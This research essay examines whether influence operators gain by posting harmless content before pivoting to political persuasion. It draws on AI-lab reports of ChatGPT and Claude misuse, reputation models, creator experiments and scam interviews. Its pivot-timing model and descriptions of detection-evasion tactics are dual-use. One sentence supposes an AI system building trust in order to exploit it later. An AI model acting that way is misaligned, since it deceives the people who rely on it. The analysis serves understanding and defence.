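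To test whether quality had suffered, they then had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from either before or after the switch. Both sets were persuasive, with readers agreeing with an article's main claim more than a baseline group did. The older articles were very slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

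This shows that a model could match human-written propaganda while the operators published a lot more of it, but not that the filler helped. All 20 articles in the experiment were about the war, and nobody compared a planted story on a site with filler to the same story on a site without it. The yacht story doesn't show that filler helped either, because the network behind DC Weekly also spread its stories through social media and outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt.

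An operation in Argentina came closer to using harmless filler. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine police had arrested. In the February 2026 report, OpenAI says the operators used ChatGPT to write short articles about general Argentine news for Facebook pages that posed as local outlets. Some of the pages also ran articles supporting Rudnev. Most of the pages had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions, comments and shares. OpenAI still gave the operation a high grade, at the low end of Category Four, because some regional news sites had published its articles.

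### Personas that aim for long relationships

Some commercial operators run personas that behave more like members of a community than like news outlets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a service that ran more than 100 such personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to keep each persona consistent and to decide whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, but the operator favored long-term engagement and moderate political views over virality.

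That preference for patience is consistent with an operator trying to earn trust. But each persona had a political alignment that suited a client, so there is no sign of a harmless phase. The number of real accounts the personas engaged with is also weak evidence of trust, since a persona can engage with someone who ignores it.

Anthropic took the case as a reason to look for measures of relationship-building to use alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* develops this criticism, arguing that the scale works for operations that seek virality but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. The scale was built to measure broadcast influence and could badly underrate influence through personal relationships. For example, a persona that had won the trust of ten legislators' aides in a single discussion group would stay in Category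 One until that trust led to a concrete action that investigators could trace to the persona.

Two newer cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers nine influence operations. In both, the operators delayed part of the operation, but they didn't hold back the political message as a staged campaign would. One was a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its software "warmed up" each account, making it look real for a while before the operators used it. The steps Anthropic mentions are technical, such as regularly renewing an account's cookies and internet address. They would help an account get past X's detection software, but they wouldn't make a Malaysian voter trust it.

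In the other case, Anthropic linked a network of Instagram accounts and other channels to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The network's first posts were already political, but they left out the movement's name so that its propaganda would look like neutral news. The operators also had an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, which let them exploit trust he had already earned. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved.

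### Popular pictures and second-hand audiences

The clearest evidence that harmless AI content can attract a large audience comes from people who wanted money. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made pictures. Common subjects were log cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus. Half of the pages had more than 81,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen, from a page that used to be about cooking, got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023. Many commenters did not seem to realise that the pictures were artificial, and some congratulated a child on a painting when both were AI-generated.

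Many of these pages pivoted to making money. Spammers used the first comment under a picture to link to a website full of advertisements. Scammers offered to sell products that did not exist or asked for personal details. DiResta and Goldstein could see that other pages were growing but not what their owners ultimately wanted. They found no page that had gathered followers with pictures and then begun covert political persuasion. A few pages ran political advertisements, but there was no evidence that these were manipulative.

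DiResta and Goldstein found several of the pages through Facebook's recommendations, which favour pages that are already doing well, so their study can't show how often the method succeeds. High view counts also don't mean that a page built a relationship with its viewers. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of views in Facebook's feed that went to posts from sources the user had no connection with rose from 8% to 24%, so a picture could reach millions of people who had never chosen to follow the page and might never see the page again.

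Some of the pages already had followers from an earlier use. Fifty had changed their names, often after covering an entirely different subject. Somebody took over a touring rock band's page, which had about 9,400 followers, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI-made pictures. It gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. The jump was so sudden that many of the new followers may have been fake.

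Political operators use second-hand accounts too. One Facebook page in the Godsin operation began as "Farmtown5" and became "Kenya Watchtower", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes a China-linked front called Focus Lens News, which had 17,000 followers on X. Its account was created in 2014, posted for three days under another name, and then posted nothing for almost ten years. OpenAI advises caution about the follower count because hijacked accounts often have a history like this.

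After an account changes hands this way, its record can look like a staged campaign, with harmless posts followed by political ones, although nobody planned the whole sequence.

### What AI changes, and what limits it

AI has made filler much easier to produce. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used a single Claude account. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude rewrote real news stories for different countries, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions or adding politics to a story that had none. Few organisations could have afforded enough writers to do this by hand. Nobody has published an operator's financial records, so the size of the saving is unknown.

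The same agency gave each site its own X account and had more than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, to comment on the articles. With AI, an operator can now run far more personas than its staff could write for. It can also work in languages that its staff speak badly or not at all, without the mistakes that used to give foreign operators away. The Burke operators told ChatGPT to remove any hint that they were Russian, but they were less careful elsewhere. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, and a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

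AI has not been shown to change how many people these operations reach. The French agency's network was rated Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and most of its articles drew little visible response. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases also drew little response, although the company stopped several of the operations before they could build an audience. The widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help write for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. The operation was a Category Four because the station already had listeners.

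A Russia-linked operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food" used ChatGPT to write social media posts in batches and published them through different accounts. OpenAI found that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and thinks the popularity of the accounts was probably a main reason. If so, AI has made posts easier to produce, but an operator who wants them to be read still has to build an audience, buy one or steal one.

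## Why would a manipulator spend months being harmless?

Building an audience takes longer than buying or stealing one. An operator who posts recipes for three months has to pay for those posts, and the platform may remove the account before the operator gets any use from it. The trust gained in that time has to be worth more than the delay and the risk. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s, usually with advisers, sellers or spies in mind.

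### Sobel's friend and enemy

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) set out the model that most later work builds on. In it, a receiver makes a series of decisions and relies on a sender who knows something she does not. The sender may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Either can claim to be a friend, so she has to judge him by what he does.

In each round, chance determines how much is at stake. The sender learns the facts and reports them, truly or falsely. The receiver acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true. A friend always tells the truth. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is a friend with probability p, and expects an enemy to tell the truth in this round with probability q. After a true report, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, changes her estimate to

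p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

After a lie her estimate drops to zero, because no friend would have lied.

An enemy can therefore deceive her only once. He weighs what a lie would gain him today, which depends on the stakes, against what his credibility could gain him later. He tells the truth until the stakes are high enough, then lies, or as Sobel puts it, decides to "cash in on his reputation". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in this literature as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. In a staged campaign, the recipes take the place of the true reports, and a close election might be the point when the stakes are high enough to lie.

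Governments face a similar decision about double agents and cracked codes. Axelrod (1979) points out in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that using such a resource usually risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's motives can be enough to make a reputation worth building. Without any uncertainty, an enemy has no reason to build one. Everyone knows he will lie in the last round, so he has no reputation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Confidence Game* (2026) draws on this work to model people who delegate tasks to AI agents without knowing what type they are dealing with.

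### Why a perfect record can prove nothing

Good behaviour is evidence that the sender is a friend only if some enemies would have behaved badly. If every enemy is sure to tell the truth in the early rounds, q is 1 and a true report does not change the receiver's estimate.

In an example from Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), a board has to fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, for five terms. A dependable candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more capable one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants, and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he sincerely shares its preference. For a single term it would choose the dependable candidate.

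The board has five terms to fill and starts with the capable candidate. An impostor would follow the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the job, so the board's estimate of the chance that the candidate is genuine stays at one in three. In the fourth term, an impostor would reveal himself half the time, so if the candidate behaves well then, the estimate rises to one in two. In the fifth, an impostor would do as he liked, and the board would have no reason to prefer either candidate.

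So the board employs the man for three terms because it expects even an impostor to behave for the time being. It trusts him no more than it did at the start. People who follow a harmless page are in much the same position, so the page may gain followers without gaining any trust. They can enjoy pictures of log cabins for months without deciding whether the page's owner is honest, since nothing they do depends on the answer.

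An impostor can win more trust by doing something that most impostors would not. According to the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, the Soviet services were willing to give up information of real value to make the other side believe in an important double agent. An operator gives up almost nothing by tweeting about a footballer's charity, so the tweet should earn much less trust from a careful reader.

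Readers also need a record to judge by. Best and Quigley note in *Persuasion for the Long-Run* that persuaders can rely on their history of honesty only if somebody has recorded it. On a platform where an owner can rename a page or delete its old posts, the record may be incomplete or somebody else's work.

Moving from small matters to large ones is not suspicious in itself, because a cautious person dealing with a stranger would want to do the same. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the person with the hidden bias receives advice instead of giving it. She too can behave well early on to keep the other side's cooperation. When the possible conflict of interest is large and her initial reputation is poor, the arrangement that suits both sides best begins with small stakes and raises them. The greater the conflict, the smaller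 the initial stakes and the faster they grow.

### When to pivot: an illustration

This illustration uses invented numbers. An audience thinks a new account is as likely to be honest as not, and expects an impostor to slip in 20% of periods, for example by posting something that an honest owner wouldn't. After n periods without a slip, the audience's trust is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ)

Trust reaches 0.75 after 5 periods and 0.90 after 10. The operator in this example never slips, so it benefits from the audience's experience of careless impostors, such as the staff of DC Weekly, who left a language model's notes in their articles.

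If the platform removes the account with a probability of 5% per period, and the operator's payoff is proportional to trust at the pivot, the expected payoff is trust multiplied by the chance of surviving that long. It is 0.50 if the operator pivots at once, peaks at 0.58 after 5 periods, and falls below 0.50 by the thirteenth. With a removal risk of 1%, the best moment is after 14 periods, when the expected payoff is 0.83. If a period is a week, the operator should wait five weeks at the 5% risk and about three months at the 1% risk, so waiting for months makes sense only where removal is unlikely.

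Labour costs shorten the time a manipulator spends being harmless. The table adds a labour cost for each period the account runs, measured as a share of what a fully trusted account would be worth.

| Removal risk per period | Best pivot with free labour | Best pivot when labour costs 2% | Best pivot when labour costs 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | after 5 periods | after 2 periods | after 5 periods |
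| 1% | after 14 periods | after 8 periods | after 13 periods |

If AI cut labour costs to a tenth, an operator would wait much longer before trying to steer beliefs. Further savings would barely lengthen the wait, because the risk of removal would then limit it.

In *Paths to Influence*, Linvill and Warren (2023) model an operator who chooses between inputs such as paid staff, simple bots and AI-generated posts according to their price and productivity. They expect the operator to use cheap bots and recycled content when it wants only a little influence, and carefully made material when it wants a lot. If AI makes convincing personas cheap, operators may be able to spend months building trust with targets who were not worth the effort before.

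An operator with many accounts can lose some and keep going, but this doesn't change the best time for each account to start steering beliefs unless running them together makes them easier to catch. It often does, because platforms tend to remove whole networks at once.

AI could also eventually make a clean record less valuable. If audiences learned that impostors now slip up in only 5% of periods, ten clean periods would raise trust to 0.63 instead of 0.90. With a removal risk of 5%, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. Operators have the most to gain while audiences still expect impostors to slip up often.

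The same calculation would apply to an AI system whose training rewarded delayed payoffs. In both cases, it assumes that trust earned with recipes carries over fully to politics, and only field evidence can show whether it does.

### Deceiving a little all the time

The enemy in Sobel's model saves his credibility for one lie because the receiver always finds out, but real audiences often don't. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. Investors can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie or an honest mistake, so a manipulator can mislead them repeatedly. Morris (1997) describes the bad adviser in both models as sometimes telling the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it. Political opinions are even harder to check than forecasts, because no later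 event shows a voter that she was wrong to dislike a candidate.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) examines whether a manipulator gains anything by building trust and then exploiting it. Its example is an online seller of used phones with a public honesty score. The score rises when the seller admits that a phone is faulty and falls only when someone detects a lie. A seller who lies about half of the faulty phones, and whose buyers detect one lie in five, would settle at a score of about 0.83 under the paper's updating rule.

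When a seller's credibility score adjusts slowly, no strategy earns more than keeping it at one well-chosen level, so repeatedly building up credibility and then exploiting it brings no extra profit. If buyers allow for undetected lies, the seller gains nothing by managing the score and does best by either always being honest or always lying.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a clever manipulator would naturally be patient, because it suggests that a steady mixture, like Delmer's cover and dirt, will often work at least as well. The IRA's local news feeds may have worked this way. Their stories were real, but Linvill and Warren cite research by Ehrett and colleagues showing that the feeds portrayed the world as dangerous, especially for vulnerable minorities, far more often than the outlets they copied did. An operator who can influence people by choosing which true stories to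 share has less need to pivot.

But the result concerns average sales to an endless series of buyers. In simulations, Arcaklioglu and Eksin found that cycles were profitable when demand was seasonal. Political operators may well be an exception, because elections come at fixed dates and influence is worth much more just before them. The same goes for someone who wants one large favour from one person.

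### Familiarity, liking and small requests

In these models, people trust a source because its record is evidence of honesty. Psychologists have studied several other reasons a harmless phase might help.

One reason is that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled the results of 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. Many of the experiments used simple material such as shapes, unfamiliar words or photographs of faces. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) found that liking rises at first but falls after many exposures, so a long harmless phase could bore people. People can also like a familiar page without believing what it says about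 a tax.

A source's characteristics can affect persuasion more directly. *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) found that these characteristics explained about 9% of the variation in persuasion, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3. Expertise had the largest effect, explaining about 16%. These averages come from studies that reported significant results, so they are probably too high. Still, they suggest that an operator would gain more from seeming knowledgeable than from being charming, which may be why the Burke Institute wanted professors.

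A small request can also make people more likely to agree to a large one later, a technique known as the foot in the door. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had asked, about two weeks earlier, to display a small sign about safe driving. Just under half agreed when the earlier request was about a different cause or was to sign a petition.

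Later studies found much weaker effects. *Fifteen years of foot-in-the-door research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) reported that nearly half of the experiments it reviewed showed no effect or the opposite one. *Sequential-request persuasive strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found a correlation below about 0.2 (less than 0.4 SD) even in favourable conditions. The technique also isn't good evidence that trust in a source builds up, because a different person made the second request in Freedman and Fraser's study. People may simply have come to see themselves as helpful. The technique best suits the personal form of a staged campaign, since an operator who has befriended a journalist can ask for a comment first and a document later.

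### Growing without being noticed

Followers are useful to an operator even if they don't trust it, because they see its posts and their reactions can lead a platform to show those posts to other people. As DiResta and Goldstein noted, Facebook's recommendations favour pages that are already doing well.

The pivot puts this at risk because people who followed a page for its log cabins may leave when it turns political, or stop reacting, which would reduce its reach. In the illustration with a 5% removal risk, losing more than 14% of the followers at the pivot would cancel the gain from waiting. With a 1% risk, the operator could lose up to 40% before the gain disappeared. Both figures compare the account with one that gained just as many followers while pushing its message from the first day.

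A source may lose trust when it moves from harmless content to persuasion, even if everything it says is true. In Morris's model, an adviser loses reputation by recommending what a biased adviser would recommend, even if the advice is good, so honest advisers sometimes keep quiet. If honest owners of hobby pages avoid politics for the same reason, a page that starts praising a candidate will look even more suspicious.

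An operator also has to grow without being caught. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said in Reuters' *Russian Operatives Sacrifice Followers to Stay Under Cover on Facebook* (2019) that the company's automated systems look for accounts that go viral very quickly, so when operators take thorough precautions, "it weakens their ability to build an audience". Facebook had just suspended 50 Instagram accounts linked to the IRA. They had about 246,000 followers in total, an average of roughly 5,000 each, whereas some of the IRA's earlier accounts had hundreds of thousands.

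The operators had shared memes and screenshots of other people's posts, probably to avoid mistakes in English. Graphika thought this gave the accounts less personality and so may have made it harder to attract followers. Another campaign created a new account for almost every post. Ben Nimmo, who was then at Graphika, told Reuters that this made the accounts harder to connect but meant that few people saw the posts. Gleicher had an interest in saying that his company's enforcement worked, and he was describing accounts that Facebook had caught. But Graphika and Nimmo described the same trade-off.

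In the illustration, the risk of removal is fixed, but operators can lower it by doing less. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models foreign agents who limit their activity for this reason. A broadcast campaign that does less reaches fewer people, so it is hard to combine a large following with a low risk of removal. This conflict is milder in the personal form, because an account that befriends one diplomat doesn't need to reach many people.

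## Does trust earned on harmless subjects carry over to politics?

A staged campaign works only if people who trust a source about recipes also trust it about politics. The studies of the IRA's audiences did not test whether they do. The closest evidence comes from social media creators. Many of them post mainly about food, fashion or family life and only occasionally mention politics, so researchers can compare them with creators who post mainly about politics.

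### Five new creators to follow

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged most of them to follow five new creators each, matched to their interests by software. Two of the researchers helped run the programme that some of the creators belonged to, but those two had no access to the data.

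The experiment randomly assigned participants to different types of creator. The mostly political creators covered the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view. The mostly apolitical creators usually posted about subjects such as food, fashion or history, but they also held fellowships from the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten videos a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or health. These videos favoured no party but leaned liberal, for example by discussing how corporate power pushes up prices. The non-political creators posted content such as comedy, travel and animal videos. Other participants received the initiative's messages by text and email instead, and a control group received nothing.

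A language model classified 77% of videos from the mostly political creators as broadly political, compared with 20% of videos from the mostly apolitical creators and 10% from the non-political creators.

Chmel and colleagues also randomised the incentives. Some participants got only the recommendations. Others could earn a dollar for each creator they proved they were following, and 69% sent proof for all five at the start. A third group could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the creators' videos. The quizzes asked only about non-political details so that they would not teach politics themselves. This group won 63% of the available payments and reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. Among participants who shared their YouTube histories, the quiz group had watched six to eight videos from each creator there, and the control group about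 one across all five. Recommendations alone, or with the dollar, raised viewing by only about 30% as much as the quizzes did.

The main results therefore come from the participants who had quizzes, about 360 for each type of creator before some dropped out. Chmel and colleagues combined participants' views on policies, parties and candidates into one index, with higher scores being more liberal. The table gives differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

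| Comparison | Week before the election | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical creators against control group | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Mostly political creators against control group | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.18) |
| Mostly apolitical against non-political creators | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| Mostly political against non-political creators | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21) |
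| Mostly apolitical against mostly political creators | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |

These effects are small, but Chmel and colleagues point out that they are slightly larger than those another team found by having people watch CNN instead of Fox News for almost six hours a week over four weeks. They also cite a month-long experiment in which following creators did not change college students' attitudes.

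The effects look larger when compared with the non-political creators partly because the people who followed those creators moved to the right before the election. Chmel and colleagues' best explanation is that the quizzes led a fairly liberal group to spend more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. The mostly apolitical creators had no clear effect on the index in either survey compared with the control group.

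In January, participants decided how to divide $100 between ten non-profit organisations, and the researchers carried out 50 of these decisions. 61% of the control group gave something to a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people who followed mostly apolitical creators (95% interval 7 to 19) and 8 or 9 points higher among those who followed mostly political ones (2 to 15). After correcting for the many outcomes they had tested, Chmel and colleagues were most confident about the donations and a rise in political knowledge. They estimated a chance of up to 30% that their findings on attitudes were false positives.

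The results for voting were different. People who followed mostly political creators were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris than people who followed non-political ones, though Chmel and colleagues are cautious about this because they saw nothing similar in the races for Congress. For the mostly apolitical creators, the difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8.

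### Three times as persuasive per video?

According to the paper, mostly apolitical creators were about three times as persuasive per political video as partisan creators, but their total influence was about the same, or perhaps a little less. Gizmodo left out "per political video" and reported that they had about three times the influence of partisan creators.

The figure concerns how favourably people saw the parties just before the election, and the published results give roughly the same number. On the index for the Democratic Party, people who followed mostly apolitical creators scored 0.088 SD higher than those who followed non-political ones, and people who followed mostly political creators scored 0.126 SD higher. Participants watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators. About 12 of these would have been political for the mostly apolitical group, and about 46 for the mostly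 political group. The effect per political video was therefore about 0.0073 SD for the first group and 0.0027 SD for the second, a ratio of 2.7.

Other reasonable ways to calculate this ratio give very different answers. Measured against the control group, the two effects are 0.009 and 0.047 SD, which makes the mostly apolitical creators only three quarters as persuasive per political video. If the comparison is still with the non-political creators but subtracts the number of political videos those creators posted, the ratio rises to almost five. The effects are also uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.088 runs from zero to 0.18, so the data are compatible with the mostly apolitical creators having had no effect on this measure.

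Dividing by the number of videos also assumes that the fortieth political video has as much effect as the first. If the first few have most of the effect, anyone who posts little about politics will show a larger effect per video, whether or not people trust them.

Chmel and colleagues also didn't vary the number of political videos separately from the people who made them. All the mostly apolitical creators had the initiative's help with their political videos, but only six of the 20 mostly political creators did. Random assignment makes the comparison of total effects fair, but not the comparison per video, because any of these differences could explain the ratio.

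The randomised comparison is still relevant to staged campaigns. A feed with one political video in five shifted people's views about as much as one with nearly four in five, as far as the experiment could detect.

### Was it trust?

Participants trusted the mostly apolitical creators more. In January, they rated these creators 0.29 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale than other participants rated the mostly political creators (95% interval 0.12 to 0.46). Chmel and colleagues conclude that creators can persuade either by posting a lot about politics or by posting little about it and earning trust.

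However, participants trusted the non-political creators, the most harmless group, no more than the mostly political ones. If avoiding politics earned trust, participants should have trusted the non-political creators most. The mostly apolitical creators may have had some other advantage. The initiative chose its fellows partly for their rapport with their audiences, and participants found them more informative than the non-political creators.

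People trusted the mostly apolitical creators more, but they felt about equally connected to all three types of creator. By January, they felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about a quarter of their creators, which suggests that parasocial relationships can form within five months.

The results for the text messages and emails are another reason to doubt that trust carries over to politics. The messages covered much the same issues but didn't come from a familiar creator. Just before the election, people who received them scored within 0.01 SD of those who followed mostly apolitical creators (95% interval for the difference −0.07 to 0.08). The creators may have had a more lasting effect, since by January their followers were 8 percentage points more likely to donate to a liberal cause than people who got the messages (95% interval 2 to 14).

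Participants who rated their creators more trustworthy and felt closer to them also moved further to the left, as one would expect if trust made the videos more persuasive. But they gave these ratings after months of watching, and people may come to trust a creator whose videos have persuaded them. When Chmel and colleagues instead used information from before the experiment to predict who would like their creators, they found a similar but less precise pattern.

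### When chefs wrote about a war

The experiment used paid quizzes to keep people watching, so it provides little evidence about how many followers leave when a source turns political. In an early plan for the project, *How Social Media Influencers Shape the Politics of Young Adults*, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2024) also intended to study what "going political" does to a creator's audience. An experiment on this is hard to run because researchers would need many creators willing to change the content they make a living from.

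The Israel–Hamas war, which began in October 2023, led some popular chefs on Instagram to add political commentary to their posts about food. These chefs' own identities connected them closely to the conflict. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) uses millions of posts and comments to compare popular chefs' accounts before and after the war began. It tracks engagement overall and, separately, among loyal followers, who had commented often and for a long time. Kim and York presented an earlier version of the study, *Food for Thought*, at a conference.

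The political posts drew more engagement overall, but loyal followers withdrew, and more so from chefs whose posts became more political. Even an audience that shared the chef's politics withdrew. Some followers had evidently come for the cooking and did not want politics from a chef.

A pivot can therefore increase an account's reach while driving away the people the harmless phase was meant to win, and the newcomers have no history with the source. An operator who wants as many people as possible to see a message might accept this, but one who relies on trust to make the message convincing would lose much of what they had built over months. The simple calculation of when to pivot counted every lost follower equally, so it probably understates the loss if the most trusting followers leave first. In the personal form of a staged campaign, no newcomers replace a friend who loses interest.

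The link with the amount of politics suggests that an operator would lose less by adding political content a little at a time than by devoting the whole account to its message. That would again favour something like Delmer's mixture over a sharp pivot.

The chefs chose whether to speak and how much to say, so those who said most may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their followers. Comments are also an imperfect measure of trust. *Unexpected Voices* interprets the withdrawal as a loss of parasocial trust, but a follower who stops commenting may still read every post and believe it. Few subjects divide people as much as this war did, so a chef who spoke up about a less divisive one, such as the minimum wage, might have lost fewer followers.

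These differences may explain why the chefs seemed to lose loyalty over politics while the mostly apolitical creators stayed popular. The creators' new followers saw their political videos as part of the usual mix, and the subjects were milder. In the month after the quizzes ended, people who shared their YouTube histories still watched several videos a week from their assigned creators, and this was true for all three types of creator. A source that touches on politics from the start may therefore keep its audience more easily than one that changes suddenly, although no study has compared the two directly.

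### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, showed only entertainment and reached some parts of Italy earlier than others. Berlusconi first ran for office more than a decade later, in 1994. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) used the network's uneven spread to compare people who had early access with people who got it later.

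People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. It came mainly from heavy viewers, who were either very young or elderly.

The study by Durante and colleagues gives no sign that Berlusconi planned his channels as a staged campaign, though they resemble one with a very long harmless phase. Viewers also did not need to trust him for the channels to help him. The researchers found that people who had watched the channels as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and they suggest that this made those viewers more open to his populist rhetoric. If so, another politician with similar rhetoric could have benefited too, whereas trust in Berlusconi would have helped only him and his allies.

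The childhood explanation doesn't cover the elderly viewers, who were adults when Mediaset arrived. They may have grown fond of the channels or their owner. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) proposes that the programmes had a lasting cultural influence through the values and worldviews they carried. This would again be influence through the content itself, not through trust in the broadcaster. The Italian case is good evidence that entertainment can affect votes many years later, but weak evidence that trust carried over from one subject to another.

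### Four minutes with a stranger

A likeable source can also persuade people who are new to it. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some saw real videos by influencers who praise China, some saw videos from Chinese state media, and the rest saw videos unrelated to China or politics. The influencers made people more favourable towards China, while state media made them less favourable.

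The experiment didn't show participants harmless content first, so trust built up over time can't explain the influencers' success. The source may have mattered immediately, but the message may have mattered too, because the most effective influencer videos mostly showed how advanced the Chinese economy is. Before watching, all participants learned that they might see content from the Chinese government, which a real operator would not tell them.

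Incerti and colleagues also studied 204 pro-China influencers on the real TikTok. More than half posted about culture, including food, travel and humour, and fewer than a quarter posted about politics. When the aim is to improve a country's image, a pleasant travel video can persuade viewers by itself, so the operator doesn't need to move on to politics.

If strangers can change opinions in four minutes, some of what the mostly apolitical creators achieved in four months may not have depended on the trust they had earned. To show that a harmless phase helps, researchers would have to find that people respond more to a source they have known for weeks than to an equally likeable stranger with the same message.

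### Real people, and no control over the timing

The creators and chefs appeared as themselves, and cooking or comedy was their actual work. The Better Internet Initiative picked fellows partly because their values were compatible with its own, so the fellows probably believed most of what they said about politics. Someone running a fake persona has to invent the personal history that makes a creator seem genuine, and can lose the audience's trust all at once if the persona is exposed. Followers who suspect nothing might trust a fake cook as readily as a real one, but none of these studies tested that.

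None of them randomised the length of the harmless phase either. The mostly apolitical creators posted about politics throughout the experiment, so a new follower could have seen a political video in the first week. The chefs won loyal followers with food before they turned to politics, but the outbreak of the war determined when they switched. Mediaset's uneven spread comes closest to random assignment, since it gave some Italians more years of entertainment than others before Berlusconi ran for office, but the places that got the channels early may have differed in other ways. To find out whether three months of recipes builds more influence than one week, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one or the other and then have the same source make the same political argument to both groups.

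## What happens when an AI has days or weeks to work on someone?

Creators and chefs speak to thousands of followers at once, but an AI can talk to one person every day, as in the personal form of a staged campaign. Two experiments have come close to testing this approach, with different results. In the first, an AI spent a week befriending people and got about two and a half times as many of them to do what it asked as a human partner did. In the second, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing with its users about an economic policy, and their views barely changed.

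### A scam in three stages

The first experiment imitates a romance-baiting scam, in which a stranger befriends someone online, builds a romantic or platonic bond over weeks or months, and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, mostly from compounds in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates run these scams. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking who had worked under threat of violence. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims.

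The three stages are called Hook, Line and Sinker. During the Hook, workers message strangers while pretending to have the wrong number, or approach them through dating profiles. They soon ask about each person's job, family, daily schedule and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

The Line is the harmless phase. For weeks or months, the worker sends frequent personal messages, mirrors the target's interests and becomes part of their day. The worker doesn't ask for money, but prepares for the pivot. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and occasionally made small investments. The industry was chosen because most men wouldn't ask for details about it. Later in the Line, the persona starts to share financial expertise, as a mentor would.

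In the Sinker, a senior operator takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. The victim soon sees small gains and can often withdraw real money. The scammers then press the victim to invest much more, and when the victim tries to withdraw it, they invent fees or freeze the account. The early withdrawals are more convincing than the weeks of friendly messages because they cost the scammers money.

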